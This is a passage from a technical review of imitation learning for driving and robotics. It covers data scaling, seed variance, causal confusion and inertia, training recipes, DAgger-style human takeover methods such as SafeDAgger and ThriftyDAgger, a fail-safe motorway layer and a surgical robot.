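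More data can therefore make a policy worse even when the data are not biased. Bias may still have contributed in CARLA. The robot arm's policies got slightly worse at the same kind of task they had trained on, whereas in CARLA, 10 and 100 hours gave similar results under training conditions and the large drop came in a new town with new weather. Park and Levine did not test such a change of surroundings, so narrow data remain a plausible cause of the 36-point drop on empty streets.

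A different rule for when to stop training might have changed the comparison between 10 and 100 hours. Codevilla and colleagues stopped once the error on held-back recordings had risen at three checks, but Park and Levine found that policies at the point of lowest validation loss performed substantially worse than the same policies after further training.

### More data in later driving studies

BC trained on real recordings has improved with more data, up to a point. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, 2026) trained a small policy with 1.4 million parameters on up to 80,000 of Waymo's nine-second scenes, leaving out those with traffic lights or overpasses. They then ran it in a simulator on scenes it had not been trained on. The ranges show the spread over three seeds.

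| Training scenes | Reached the goal | Hit a vehicle | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.2% ± 3.4 | 18.3% ± 1.1 | 35.2% ± 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 54.3% ± 1.7 | 10.7% ± 2.4 | 11.4% ± 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 61.5% ± 16.6 | 7.3% ± 1.9 | 6.7% ± 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 70.9% ± 1.8 | 6.0% ± 0.2 | 7.7% ± 3.0 |
| 40,000 | 56.6% ± 15.9 | 7.1% ± 3.6 | 6.9% ± 1.0 |
| 80,000 | 58.7% ± 3.4 | 7.3% ± 1.5 | 6.5% ± 0.3 |

The policy improved quickly up to 10,000 or 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. With 80,000 scenes it reached the goal less often than with 20,000, which looks like a milder version of the 2019 result. But the training schedule may partly explain the drop. Jeon and colleagues increased the number of training steps more slowly than the number of scenes, so the policy was trained on each example about 49 times with 10,000 scenes and about 13 times with 80,000. The network may also have been too small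 to use the rest of the data.

In more than 80% of these recordings, vehicles go straight or do nothing that could be classified as a turn or as reversing. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the policy's predictions about other vehicles from the activity inside the network. More data improved these predictions mainly for the easy movements and much less for turns. Before a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. This supports the bias explanation's claim about rare events, that average performance improves while the dangerous cases remain poorly learned.

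Larger networks may keep improving for longer. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, describes a family of models that first learned to forecast the movements of road users and then drove in closed-loop tests. Their driving failures fell as a power law in the computation used for the forecasting training, which means that each tenfold increase removed the same fraction of the remaining failures. If ten times the computation halved the failures, cutting them to an eighth would take a thousand times as much.

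According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), two further studies of end-to-end driving, by Naumann and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, found steady gains from more data. Jeon and colleagues report that Zheng's group also found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenes at random.

Kieto took this idea further in a CARLA experiment with only 3.3 hours of demonstrations. His program listed the possible turns from each starting point on the map, had CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds, and kept the recording only if the car had made a turn that was still needed. The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes that were not in its training data. But 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving, because even a recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit.

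This is weak evidence that careful selection can replace volume. Kieto watched the policy drive but did not record success rates, and he has not yet compared different amounts of data. There was also no traffic, and other road users are the hard part of NoCrash. CILRS already succeeded in 90% or more of empty-town episodes in three of its four test conditions.

### What random seeds mean for certification

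A random seed determines the network's initial values and the order in which it sees the examples, so training twice on the same recordings can produce two policies that drive differently. Codevilla and colleagues took two copies of CILRS that differed only in their seed and compared them in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One often ran into other vehicles from behind. The other crashed less and completed more episodes, but ran out of time more often because it tended to stop when there was no danger.

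They then trained the network 12 times and estimated how much the random seed could change the success rate. The estimate was 23% on empty streets, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. ImageNet training reduced the first two to 4% and 12%, but the third only to 38%. The paper calls these figures variances and does not say whether they are percentage points, so they are better evidence that the spread was large than of its exact size.

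The margins of error in the main NoCrash results come from testing the same network three times, because the simulator does not behave identically each time. They do not include the spread between training runs. The margin for CILRS in dense traffic in the new conditions is 8 points, and another training run could differ by more.

A safety certificate would therefore have to apply to one particular set of network weights. Retraining a policy, even on the same data, produces a new policy that must be tested from scratch. If a policy completes 150 independent episodes without a crash, a tester can be 95% confident only that it crashes in fewer than 2% of such episodes. Showing a crash rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 episodes without a crash.

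Training several policies and keeping the best is sensible, and Codevilla and colleagues recommend multiple runs for this reason. But the best policy's score overstates how good it is. Suppose five policies would each succeed in 25% of episodes in the long run. If each drives 150 independent episodes, the best of the five will score about 29% on average, by luck. The figures for CILRS on the older CARLA benchmark come from the best of five seeds, so they may be inflated in the same way. It would be fairer to choose the policy on one set of routes and measure it on another.

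The success rate also counts all failures the same way. A car that stops for no reason and one that hits the vehicle in front both fail a NoCrash episode, but they put people at different risk and need different remedies. A certifier would need to know how each policy fails as well as how often.

Error on recordings would not reliably identify the better seed. In a related experiment, Park and Levine changed only the scale of a policy's inputs. The resulting policies had almost the same training and validation errors but very different success rates, because they acted differently in the situations they reached on their own. The recordings do not fully determine what a policy will do in situations outside them, so small differences in training can change its behaviour there.

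### Comparable tests in 2026

Bench2Drive is the closest current equivalent of NoCrash and the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Its 220 routes cover 44 kinds of scenario. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues list results for methods that learned from two different experts.

| Policy | Expert | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | Rule-based program | 94.70 | 82.1% |
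| SimLingo | Rule-based program | 85.07 | 67.3% |
| AlignDrive | RL policy | 89.07 | 73.2% |
| SparseDriveV2 | RL policy | 89.15 | 70.0% |
| UniAD | RL policy | 45.81 | 16.4% |

TFv6 learned by imitating an expert restricted to what the policy's cameras could see, so it did not have to copy reactions to hidden objects. It also uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Its success rate is far above the 24% that CILRS achieved in dense traffic under new conditions, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the routes, sensors and scoring are different. TFv6 still failed on about 39 of the 220 routes.

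Consistent demonstrations probably explain part of its success. In three runs of the same braking scenario, the rule-based expert drove at exactly the same speeds, while the RL expert's speeds varied by about 3 metres per second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced speed imitation with a score for whether each possible speed was safe. This raised UniAD's driving score from 45.81 to 74.29 but lowered TFv6's from 94.70 to 92.30. They conclude that imitation works well when the expert's speed is predictable, and that human driving is closer to the inconsistent case. CILRS also learned from a scripted expert, so the NoCrash results may be optimistic about cloning human drivers.

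Some of the other scores on Bench2Drive are less reliable. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that its comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A policy that stopped as the 100-hour CILRS did would score well on comfort, but NoCrash would count the run as a failure when time ran out.

*DriveZero* learned without human demonstrations, yet it scores 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human driver. It scores 57.1 on a harder test from the second version.

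## Policies that copy their own last action

Some cars that ran out of time on NoCrash had stopped, for example at a red light, and never started moving again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Their policy receives the car's current speed because it could not otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy can predict the expert's throttle from the speed alone, and it learns that zero speed means no throttle.

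### How standing still earns a high score

Suppose the recordings contain ten frames a second, and in 98% of the frames that show a stopped car, the car is still stopped in the next frame. The average stop then lasts 50 frames, or five seconds. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill matches the expert in 98% of these frames and is wrong only in the 2% where the expert pulls away. If a tenth of all frames show a stopped car, these errors lower the policy's accuracy on the whole data set by 0.2 percentage points.

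A policy that used the traffic light but made random errors in 3% of stopped frames would score worse on the recordings than one that copied its last action, but it would get the car moving. The copying policy never moves the car, because its lack of throttle keeps the speed at zero, and at zero speed it again applies no throttle. In the recordings, the expert ended every stop. Adding randomness would not solve this, because a policy that accelerated with a 2% chance in each frame would set off after five seconds on average, whether the light was red or green.

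Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, in line with the rise in timeouts between 10 and 100 hours. Adding more of the same driving doesn't change the 98% in the example, which explains why the habit persisted but not why it got worse.

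Their remedy was the second output of CILRS, which predicts the car's speed from the camera image. To make this prediction, the image-processing part of the network has to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights. The part that chooses the throttle can then use these signs too, so it depends less on the speed input. The table compares success rates on NoCrash with and without the extra output.

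| Test conditions | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training, empty | 92% | 97% |
| Training, regular traffic | 72% | 83% |
| Training, dense traffic | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather, empty | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 54% | 56% |
| New town and weather, dense traffic | 13% | 24% |

Speed prediction did better in all six comparisons, though the spread between random seeds makes the sizes of the differences uncertain. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars fail to restart, and they call the method "not a final solution". The speed input remains, so the network can still rely on it.

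### More information, worse driving

Codevilla and colleagues describe the inertia problem as a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that predicts the expert's action but does not cause it. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which illustrates it with two clones of the same driver. Clone A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Clone B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on the recordings, but on the road only B brakes for pedestrians, because A has learned to wait for an indicator that lights up only once the car is braking.

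In general, the previous situation and the previous action influence everything the policy observes now. Only some of what it observes causes the expert's next action, and the rest merely correlates with it. The correlation also holds in held-out recordings, so a low error on them does not rule out the problem. The correlation breaks down once the policy's own actions determine what it observes.

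To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on two versions of five simple tasks: driving an underpowered car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. Only one version of each task revealed the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-back demonstrations. The clones that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse than the clone that did not see it.

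De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two otherwise identical networks learned from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
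| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that was given history made better predictions but drove worse. The error margins for interventions and collisions are wide, though de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects in which history also worsened a cloned policy's performance.

### Finding the right cues by experiment

Their remedy is to work out which features the expert actually uses. If the observation *X* has *n* features, a mask *G* of *n* ones and zeros can keep some and hide the rest. A single network learns to imitate the expert under randomly chosen masks:

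$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each feature by its entry in the mask, and φ stands for the network's parameters. With thirty features, there are more than a billion possible masks, too many to try one by one. De Haan and colleagues therefore give each feature a weight, estimate the weights from the masks they have tried, and favour masks with a high total weight.

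One way to compare masks is to run the policy under different masks and see which ones earn the most reward. The other is to collect situations by running the policies, pick those where the masks disagree most, and ask an expert what to do in them. Comparing rewards worked better. In the valley and hopping tasks, it identified the true causes within tens of episodes, and the clones then performed nearly as well as clones that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries helped in those two tasks and took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for the hopping robot to do as well. They did not help in the Atari games.

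Both methods have to run policies that may rely on the wrong cue, which is the danger behaviour cloning was meant to avoid. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner would reach. Running the policies on a road would put the car into those situations, so the search would need a simulator. The search also needs features that each describe one thing. Both methods did worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of the valley task together. They tested the remedy only in these simple tasks.

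*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs neither rewards nor further expert queries. It uses the engineer's ability to choose each run's starting state. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a feature that the expert relies on. The experiments covered balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a simple reaching arm, both much simpler than driving in city traffic.

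### The objection that nothing is hidden

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. In causal inference, a confounder distorts the relation between a situation *s* and an action *a* only if

$$P(a\mid \mathrm{do}(s))\neq P(a\mid s)$$

The left side is the chance of the action when an experimenter sets up the situation, and the right side is the chance when the situation arises by itself. Spencer and colleagues found no difference between the two in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because the learner could observe every variable that mattered. With unlimited data covering all situations, BC would recover the expert's behaviour. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the clones fail because the data are finite or the network cannot represent the expert. A clone's remaining errors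 mostly involve a cue that predicts well on the recordings but becomes misleading through feedback from the policy's own actions, so the problem is a form of covariate shift.

In the recordings for the dashboard example, the cue does not match the braking at the moments when the driver starts to brake and releases the brake. The clone would learn the right rule if it learned to predict the driver's actions correctly in these frames, but they are rare and contribute little to the average error.

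The two accounts lead to different advice. If the clone has mistaken an effect for a cause, the engineer should find the misleading cue and hide it. If the trouble is covariate shift, the cue can stay, but training has to give more weight to the situations the clone reaches on its own. Spencer and colleagues note that a policy often needs its past actions to act smoothly, so hiding them can do harm.

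Spencer and colleagues repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different networks, and report that the clones did reasonably well. In their own tests, clones trained on 25 demonstrations matched the expert on the simplest task, balancing a pole. They scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 with a hopping robot, and 3,353 against 4,186 with a four-legged one. These results weaken the evidence from the simple tasks but have little bearing on driving. Spencer and colleagues themselves consider such benchmarks too easy to reproduce the errors seen on real vehicles.

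They concede that de Haan and colleagues would be right if something the learner cannot observe influenced the expert, since the clone would then fail even with unlimited data. This happens in driving. In a talk summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, the researcher Andreas Geiger describes scripted experts in CARLA that react to hazards the policy's sensors cannot detect. If such an expert brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the falling speed may be the clone's only sign of danger, which encourages the clone to copy it. Training on an expert without this advantage and using more closely spaced navigation points sharply reduced TFv6's infractions.

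### When more data helps

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's recordings cover the situations the learner will reach.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the recordings cover the learner's situations? | Bound on BC's extra cost | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
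| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to zero | More data and a flexible network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least rarely | The smaller of *TCuε* and *T²ε* | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | *T²ε* | An expert on call, as in DAgger |

As in the analysis of DAgger, *T* is the number of steps, *u* is the penalty for a single mistake and ε is the error rate. The clone is in any given situation at most *C* times as often as the expert. With *T* = 600, ε = 0.001 and *u* = 1, a *C* of 10 gives at most 6 bad steps, compared with 360 in the hard regime.

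The stopped car shows how large *C* can be. Suppose the expert pulls away promptly, so only one recorded frame in 100,000 shows the car still stopped at a light that has long been green. If a stuck clone spends a tenth of its time in that state, *C* is at least 10,000. The bound is then 360 again, no better than in the hard regime, even though the recordings cover the situation.

The bounds for the Goldilocks and hard regimes already assume unlimited recordings, so more of the same driving cannot improve them, but different driving can. For example, a driver who sometimes waited too long at a green light and then set off would supply the missing frames and lower *C*. In the easy regime, more data is the main remedy. An engineer who sees no improvement from extra hours therefore has reason to suspect that the network cannot reproduce the expert or that the new hours resemble the old ones.

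For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. One version runs the current policy π̂ in a simulator and gives each recorded frame a new weight in the loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\rho_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)}\,\ell\big(\pi(s),a\big)\right]$$

The fraction compares how often the policy and the expert encounter the situation. If the simulated car keeps getting stuck at green lights, the few recorded frames of that situation count for more in the next round of training, without further input from the expert. If the estimated weights are accurate, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows only in proportion to *T*. But plain BC already did so well on the standard benchmarks that ALICE had no room to show an improvement.

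More data does not remove some shortcuts. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) study a robot in which a small network learns to correct a large, fixed policy. When an operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large policy's action. If it also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can produce that part of the difference by copying the input with its sign reversed. It then has to learn the operator's whole action from the images, as if the large policy did not exist. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning, however many examples there are.

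With enough examples and a capable network, however, that clone would still act like the operator. The damage comes from training a small network to do a whole task from a few corrections, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation. Guo and colleagues solve the problem by not giving the small network the large policy's action. In their review of earlier work, they find that each form of copying has needed its own fix, apart from the burdensome option of querying an expert, as DAgger does. They also find that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

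### Removing the past from what the policy learns

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied policies that receive several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action, which they call the copycat problem. They knew which cue to remove, so they did not have to search through masks. During training, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and the policy learns to make this difficult while keeping the information it needs for the next action. The method needs only recordings, so it keeps the safety advantage of BC, but the engineer has to know the misleading cue beforehand.

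Dropout, a simpler method, hides inputs at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on them. De Haan and colleagues found that dropout helped in the valley and hopping tasks, though less than their own search did. It helped in only one of the three Atari games.

### The KE:SAI recipe

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is an openly published training recipe from Geiger's research group that combines dropout with a carefully chosen order of training. It produces py123d_garage, a policy with 68 million parameters. The policy receives the front camera's current image and the one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on one machine with eight processors. About seven of those hours came from AlpaSim's training scenes, but the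 policy did not practise in that simulator.

The recipe addresses two shortcuts. The first is the inertia problem in a moving car, which comes from assuming that the current speed will continue. This assumption is usually accurate because most recorded driving is uneventful, but a policy that relies on it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

The second shortcut is to steer towards the target points, even when one lies off the road, because this is easier than interpreting the camera image. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models*, found that this shortcut also lets a policy recover from steering errors, because a car that has drifted still heads for a point on the route.

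KE:SAI divides training into three stages and introduces each tempting input only after the network has learned to manage without it:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to recognise the road and other objects from the camera, without the speed or the target points.
2. In midtraining, a planner with access to the speed learns to drive without target points.
3. In posttraining, the image-processing part stays fixed while the planner learns to use the target points. Each point has a 91% chance of being absent, so all three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples.

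The earlier camera image gives the policy a second source of information about motion, so it does not have to infer everything from its own speed. In midtraining, the planner must also choose a branch at a fork without a target point. KE:SAI therefore trains the planner as a diffusion model, which can pick one branch instead of averaging them.

KE:SAI reports that, for the same amount of computation, adding the target points last works better than providing them from the start. It also reports that, across six benchmarks and with the same weights, the policy performs about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation. In AlpaSim, the policy outperforms NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which learned from 80,000 hours of driving. These comparisons support the recipe as a whole but do not show how much of the result comes from reducing copying.

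Gao and colleagues independently tested the policy on turns. It completed 54% of them on AlpaSim, 41% on Odyssey and 51% on HUGSIM, and its results varied less across simulators than those of the other six policies they compared. It stalled in 17%, 12% and 17% of turns respectively, and only Alpamayo 1.5 stalled more often on any of the three simulators. They do not say why the policy stalled, so copying its last action is only one possible cause. The policy still suffered from covariate shift. At junctions on AlpaSim, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 12% of frames when it started from its own positions, compared with 2–3% when it started from the human's.

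Removing the route lowered the policy's NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but it lowered success at turns by 7 to 29 percentage points in closed loop. A driver needs a route to know which exit to take, so this drop does not prove that the policy relied on a shortcut. Gao and colleagues found clearer evidence of a shortcut in a policy of their own, which they had trained further on examples of a car returning to its lane after a push. Much of what it learned was to follow the route line. When they moved the line 1.75 metres sideways, the policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, about twice as far as a comparison policy's.

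On Odyssey, where the supplied route can lie metres outside the lane at corners, the retrained policy completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had previously driven cleanly. With an accurate route it completed 11. Gao and colleagues then shifted the route at random during training, and the plan's response fell to 18%, about the same as in the comparison policy. The new policy completed 6 of the 12 turns with the inaccurate route. Across the three simulators, however, it did not complete measurably more turns than a policy trained for just as long without the new examples.

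Engineers do not simply remove information about the car's own motion, because it can improve a policy's score even though it can also lead to stalling. Gao and colleagues normally ran UniAD, another policy in their comparison, with the part that processes this information switched off, and it never stalled in their HUGSIM turns. Switching that part on raised its AlpaSim score from 0.119 to 0.213, but the car then stalled in 11 of 24 HUGSIM episodes.

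## Human takeover and safety layers: SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a surgical robot

DAgger collects its corrections by letting an imperfect policy act, which is the danger that behaviour cloning (BC) was meant to avoid. The expert labels the correct actions but does not control the car, so if the policy steers towards a barrier, DAgger records the correct steering angle but the car still hits the barrier.

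Label quality also suffers, because people steer badly when the car does not respond to them and constant labelling soon exhausts them (Zhang and Cho, 2016, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

Both problems ease if the expert takes control when the policy gets into trouble and the computer records what the expert does. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call a method human-gated if a person watches the machine and decides when to take over, as in HG-DAgger, and robot-gated if software decides when to call the person. Human gating needs somebody's constant attention, while robot gating works only if the software can tell when the policy is about to fail.

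### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho's algorithm, SafeDAgger, has a robot gate. A second network, the safety network, predicts from the current camera image whether the driving policy would disagree with the expert. A situation counts as unsafe if

$$\big(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\big)^2>\tau,\qquad \tau=0.0025$$

Here π is the policy's steering and π\* is the expert's, both on a scale from −1 to 1, so the limit is a difference of 0.05. About 22% of the first training examples exceeded it. The safety network learns from recordings that include the expert's steering, and afterwards it makes its prediction without consulting the expert.

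Training then runs in rounds:

1. The engineer trains the driving policy by BC, and trains the safety network on the policy's errors.
2. The policy drives as long as the safety network predicts agreement. When it predicts disagreement, the expert drives.
3. The engineer adds only the situations that the safety network flagged to the training data, retrains both networks and starts the next round.

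Zhang and Cho tested this in a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Their expert was a program that read the other cars' positions directly. The first cloned policy drove poorly alone, but with the safety network it completed the test without leaving the track. The expert had to drive 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of new training examples.

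A false alarm from the safety network takes some of the expert's attention. A missed warning leaves the policy in control, and nothing else in the system would catch the mistake. Zhang and Cho therefore claim that the method avoids dangerous situations only if a good safety network is available. They argue that such a network is easier to learn than driving, since it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In sample images, the network seemed to react to other cars and sharp bends.

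However, the safety network takes its input from inside the driving policy, so if the policy's image processing misses a pedestrian, the safety network is unlikely to detect them either. The definition of disagreement also leaves out braking, so a policy that drives straight at a stationary car without braking counts as agreeing with the expert until the expert would swerve.

The simulated expert could also take over instantly, at 30 decisions a second. A human needs warning, so Zhang and Cho ran another experiment in which the safety network predicted disagreement one second ahead, the time a car takes to cover 22 metres at 50 miles per hour. They reported a similar trend.

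### ThriftyDAgger

Disagreement with the expert is a poor measure of danger. As Hoque and colleagues point out, a robot gripper can stray far from the expert's path through empty air without doing harm, while a small deviation can ruin a grasp. Their algorithm, ThriftyDAgger, replaces the test for disagreement with tests for novelty and risk.

To measure novelty, ThriftyDAgger trains several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations. If their actions differ widely in some situation, the demonstrations probably did not cover it. To measure risk, it trains a function Q̂ that estimates the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for somewhat less:

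$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q(s,a)$$

The human takes over if either number exceeds its threshold. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

The supervisor sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that the same share of past situations exceeds it. The experiments used a budget of 1%. In a simulated task, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget makes the workload predictable, but the thresholds mark the riskiest 1% of situations whatever their actual risk. If a policy is in danger 5% of the time, a 1% budget leaves it in control for much of that time.

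In that task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method began with 30 demonstrations, and BC received extra demonstrations to match the help that people gave the other methods. Hoque and colleagues then tested each trained policy alone and with a person available.

| Method | Who decides on a handover | Success alone | Success with a person available |
|---|---|---|---|
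| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 24/100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | Software, by disagreement | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | Software, by disagreement, with longer takeovers | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | The human | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Software, by risk | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Software, by novelty | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Software, by both | 73/100 | 20/20 |

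As the last column shows, the robot failed in nine of 20 attempts with LazyDAgger, even though a person who could do the task was ready to help. The gate called the person too late or not at all, or took control back too soon. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Fewer handovers do not always mean less work. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

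$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where *C* is the number of handovers, *L* the time lost in switching and *I* the length of each takeover. During training, SafeDAgger needed 3.89 handovers and 19.8 human actions per successful attempt, and ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 and 43.6. By these averages, ThriftyDAgger is less work only if each switch costs the person about eight time steps or more.

Switching between human and robot control hurt performance in a study where ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, and the participants found the most pairs of cards. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three robots and had no card game to play, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks, so human attention is a weak safeguard when one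 person watches several machines.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a real da Vinci surgical robot to lay a cable around four pegs. The cloned policy failed all 15 attempts. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 on its own and in all 15 with human help.

ThriftyDAgger does not remove the danger of practice. Successful demonstrations contain no failures to learn about risk from, so the algorithm first runs the cloned policy and trains Q̂ on those runs. A misplaced cable harms nobody, but on a road somebody would have to supervise that stage without the gate's help.

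### A layer that checks every action

Instead of predicting trouble, software can calculate which actions are safe and restrict the policy to those. At the engineering company Bosch, Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a safety layer of this kind for motorway driving. An action there is a pair of accelerations, one along the road and one across it. The layer calls an action safe if the car could still escape afterwards, whatever the other vehicles did:

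$$w(s,a)=\min_{\text{fallback}}\;\max_{\text{others}}\;\max_{t}\; d(s_t)\;\le\;0$$

The quantity *d* is minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, so it is negative while the car is clear of everything. The fallbacks are emergency braking and simple evasive manoeuvres. "Others" covers every movement the surrounding vehicles could make within assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

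The layer cannot test infinitely many actions, so it divides them into a grid of boxes and tests the centre of each. It then uses a known limit on how fast *w* can change with the action. Suppose the centre of a box leaves a margin of 0.6 metres, and changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² can reduce the margin by at most 2 metres. Every action within 0.3 m/s² of the centre is then safe too, and if the box extends no further than that, the whole box is safe.

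The layer leaves an action unchanged if it lies in a safe box and otherwise moves it into the nearest one. It also stores the last fallback manoeuvre it verified, which the car carries out if the layer finds no safe box at the next step. A car that starts with a safe action therefore always has one, as long as the assumptions about its own motion and the other vehicles hold. The guarantee no longer holds if a vehicle ahead can brake harder than assumed.

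The easiest way to use such a layer is to train a policy without it and add it at deployment. Geiger and Straehle show that this can make the policy a much worse imitator. Let ε measure how far the situations and actions of the trained policy differ from the human's, *T* the number of steps and *c* the largest cost of one step. If the layer is present during training, the imitator's total cost differs from the human's by at most

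$$2\,\varepsilon\,T\,c$$

If the layer is added only at deployment, there are tasks in which the difference is at least a constant times

$$\min(\varepsilon T^2,\,T)\,c$$

For the earlier example of a one-minute drive (*T* = 600, ε = 0.001), the first bound is 1.2*c* and ε*T*² is 360.

In their example, a car follows another at a constant distance. Occasionally the policy drifts too close, and in training it learned to drop back from there. At deployment the layer forbids the close approach, and the only safe action left takes the car onto a strip beside the road. The policy never visited that strip in training and never learned to return from it, so the car stays there for the rest of the drive. It hits nothing, because the layer prevents collisions in both cases. The cost in these bounds measures how poorly the policy imitates the expert.

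The linear bound does not apply to plain BC because it assumes that training has already made the situations the policy encounters similar to those the human encounters. Geiger and Straehle do this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which one network learns to tell the policy's drives from human ones while the policy practises in a simulator until its drives are hard to distinguish from a human's.

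They tested the layer on a straight stretch of motorway, using about 1,500 vehicle paths from drone footage. The table gives results for the more flexible of their two policy types.

| Method | Average distance from the human's position over 4 s | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no layer | 0.44 | 11% |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 11% |
| Layer added at deployment | 0.59 | 0% |
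| Layer in training and deployment | 0.57 | 0% |

Unlike the penalty, the safety layer prevented every crash. But training with the layer barely improved imitation, so the quadratic result shows what can happen in bad cases. A policy also can't spend long stuck somewhere unfamiliar in only four seconds.

The zero in the last column depends on favourable test conditions. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and the simulation removed them once they were behind the car. The safety layer also received their exact positions, whereas a real car has to detect them. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that planning for the worst every driver might do can make a car overcautious. Their grid is also practical only when an action consists of very few numbers.

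### A robot that clips and cuts

In surgery, a human expert is already present and the machine can often pause. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot by imitation to perform the middle part of a gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct that carries bile and cuts between them, then does the same with the artery. This takes 17 steps, counting the returns to the starting position.

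SRT-H has two policies. According to the newsletter article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) every three seconds. It then chooses the next step, decides whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, picks an instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower policy turns one instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

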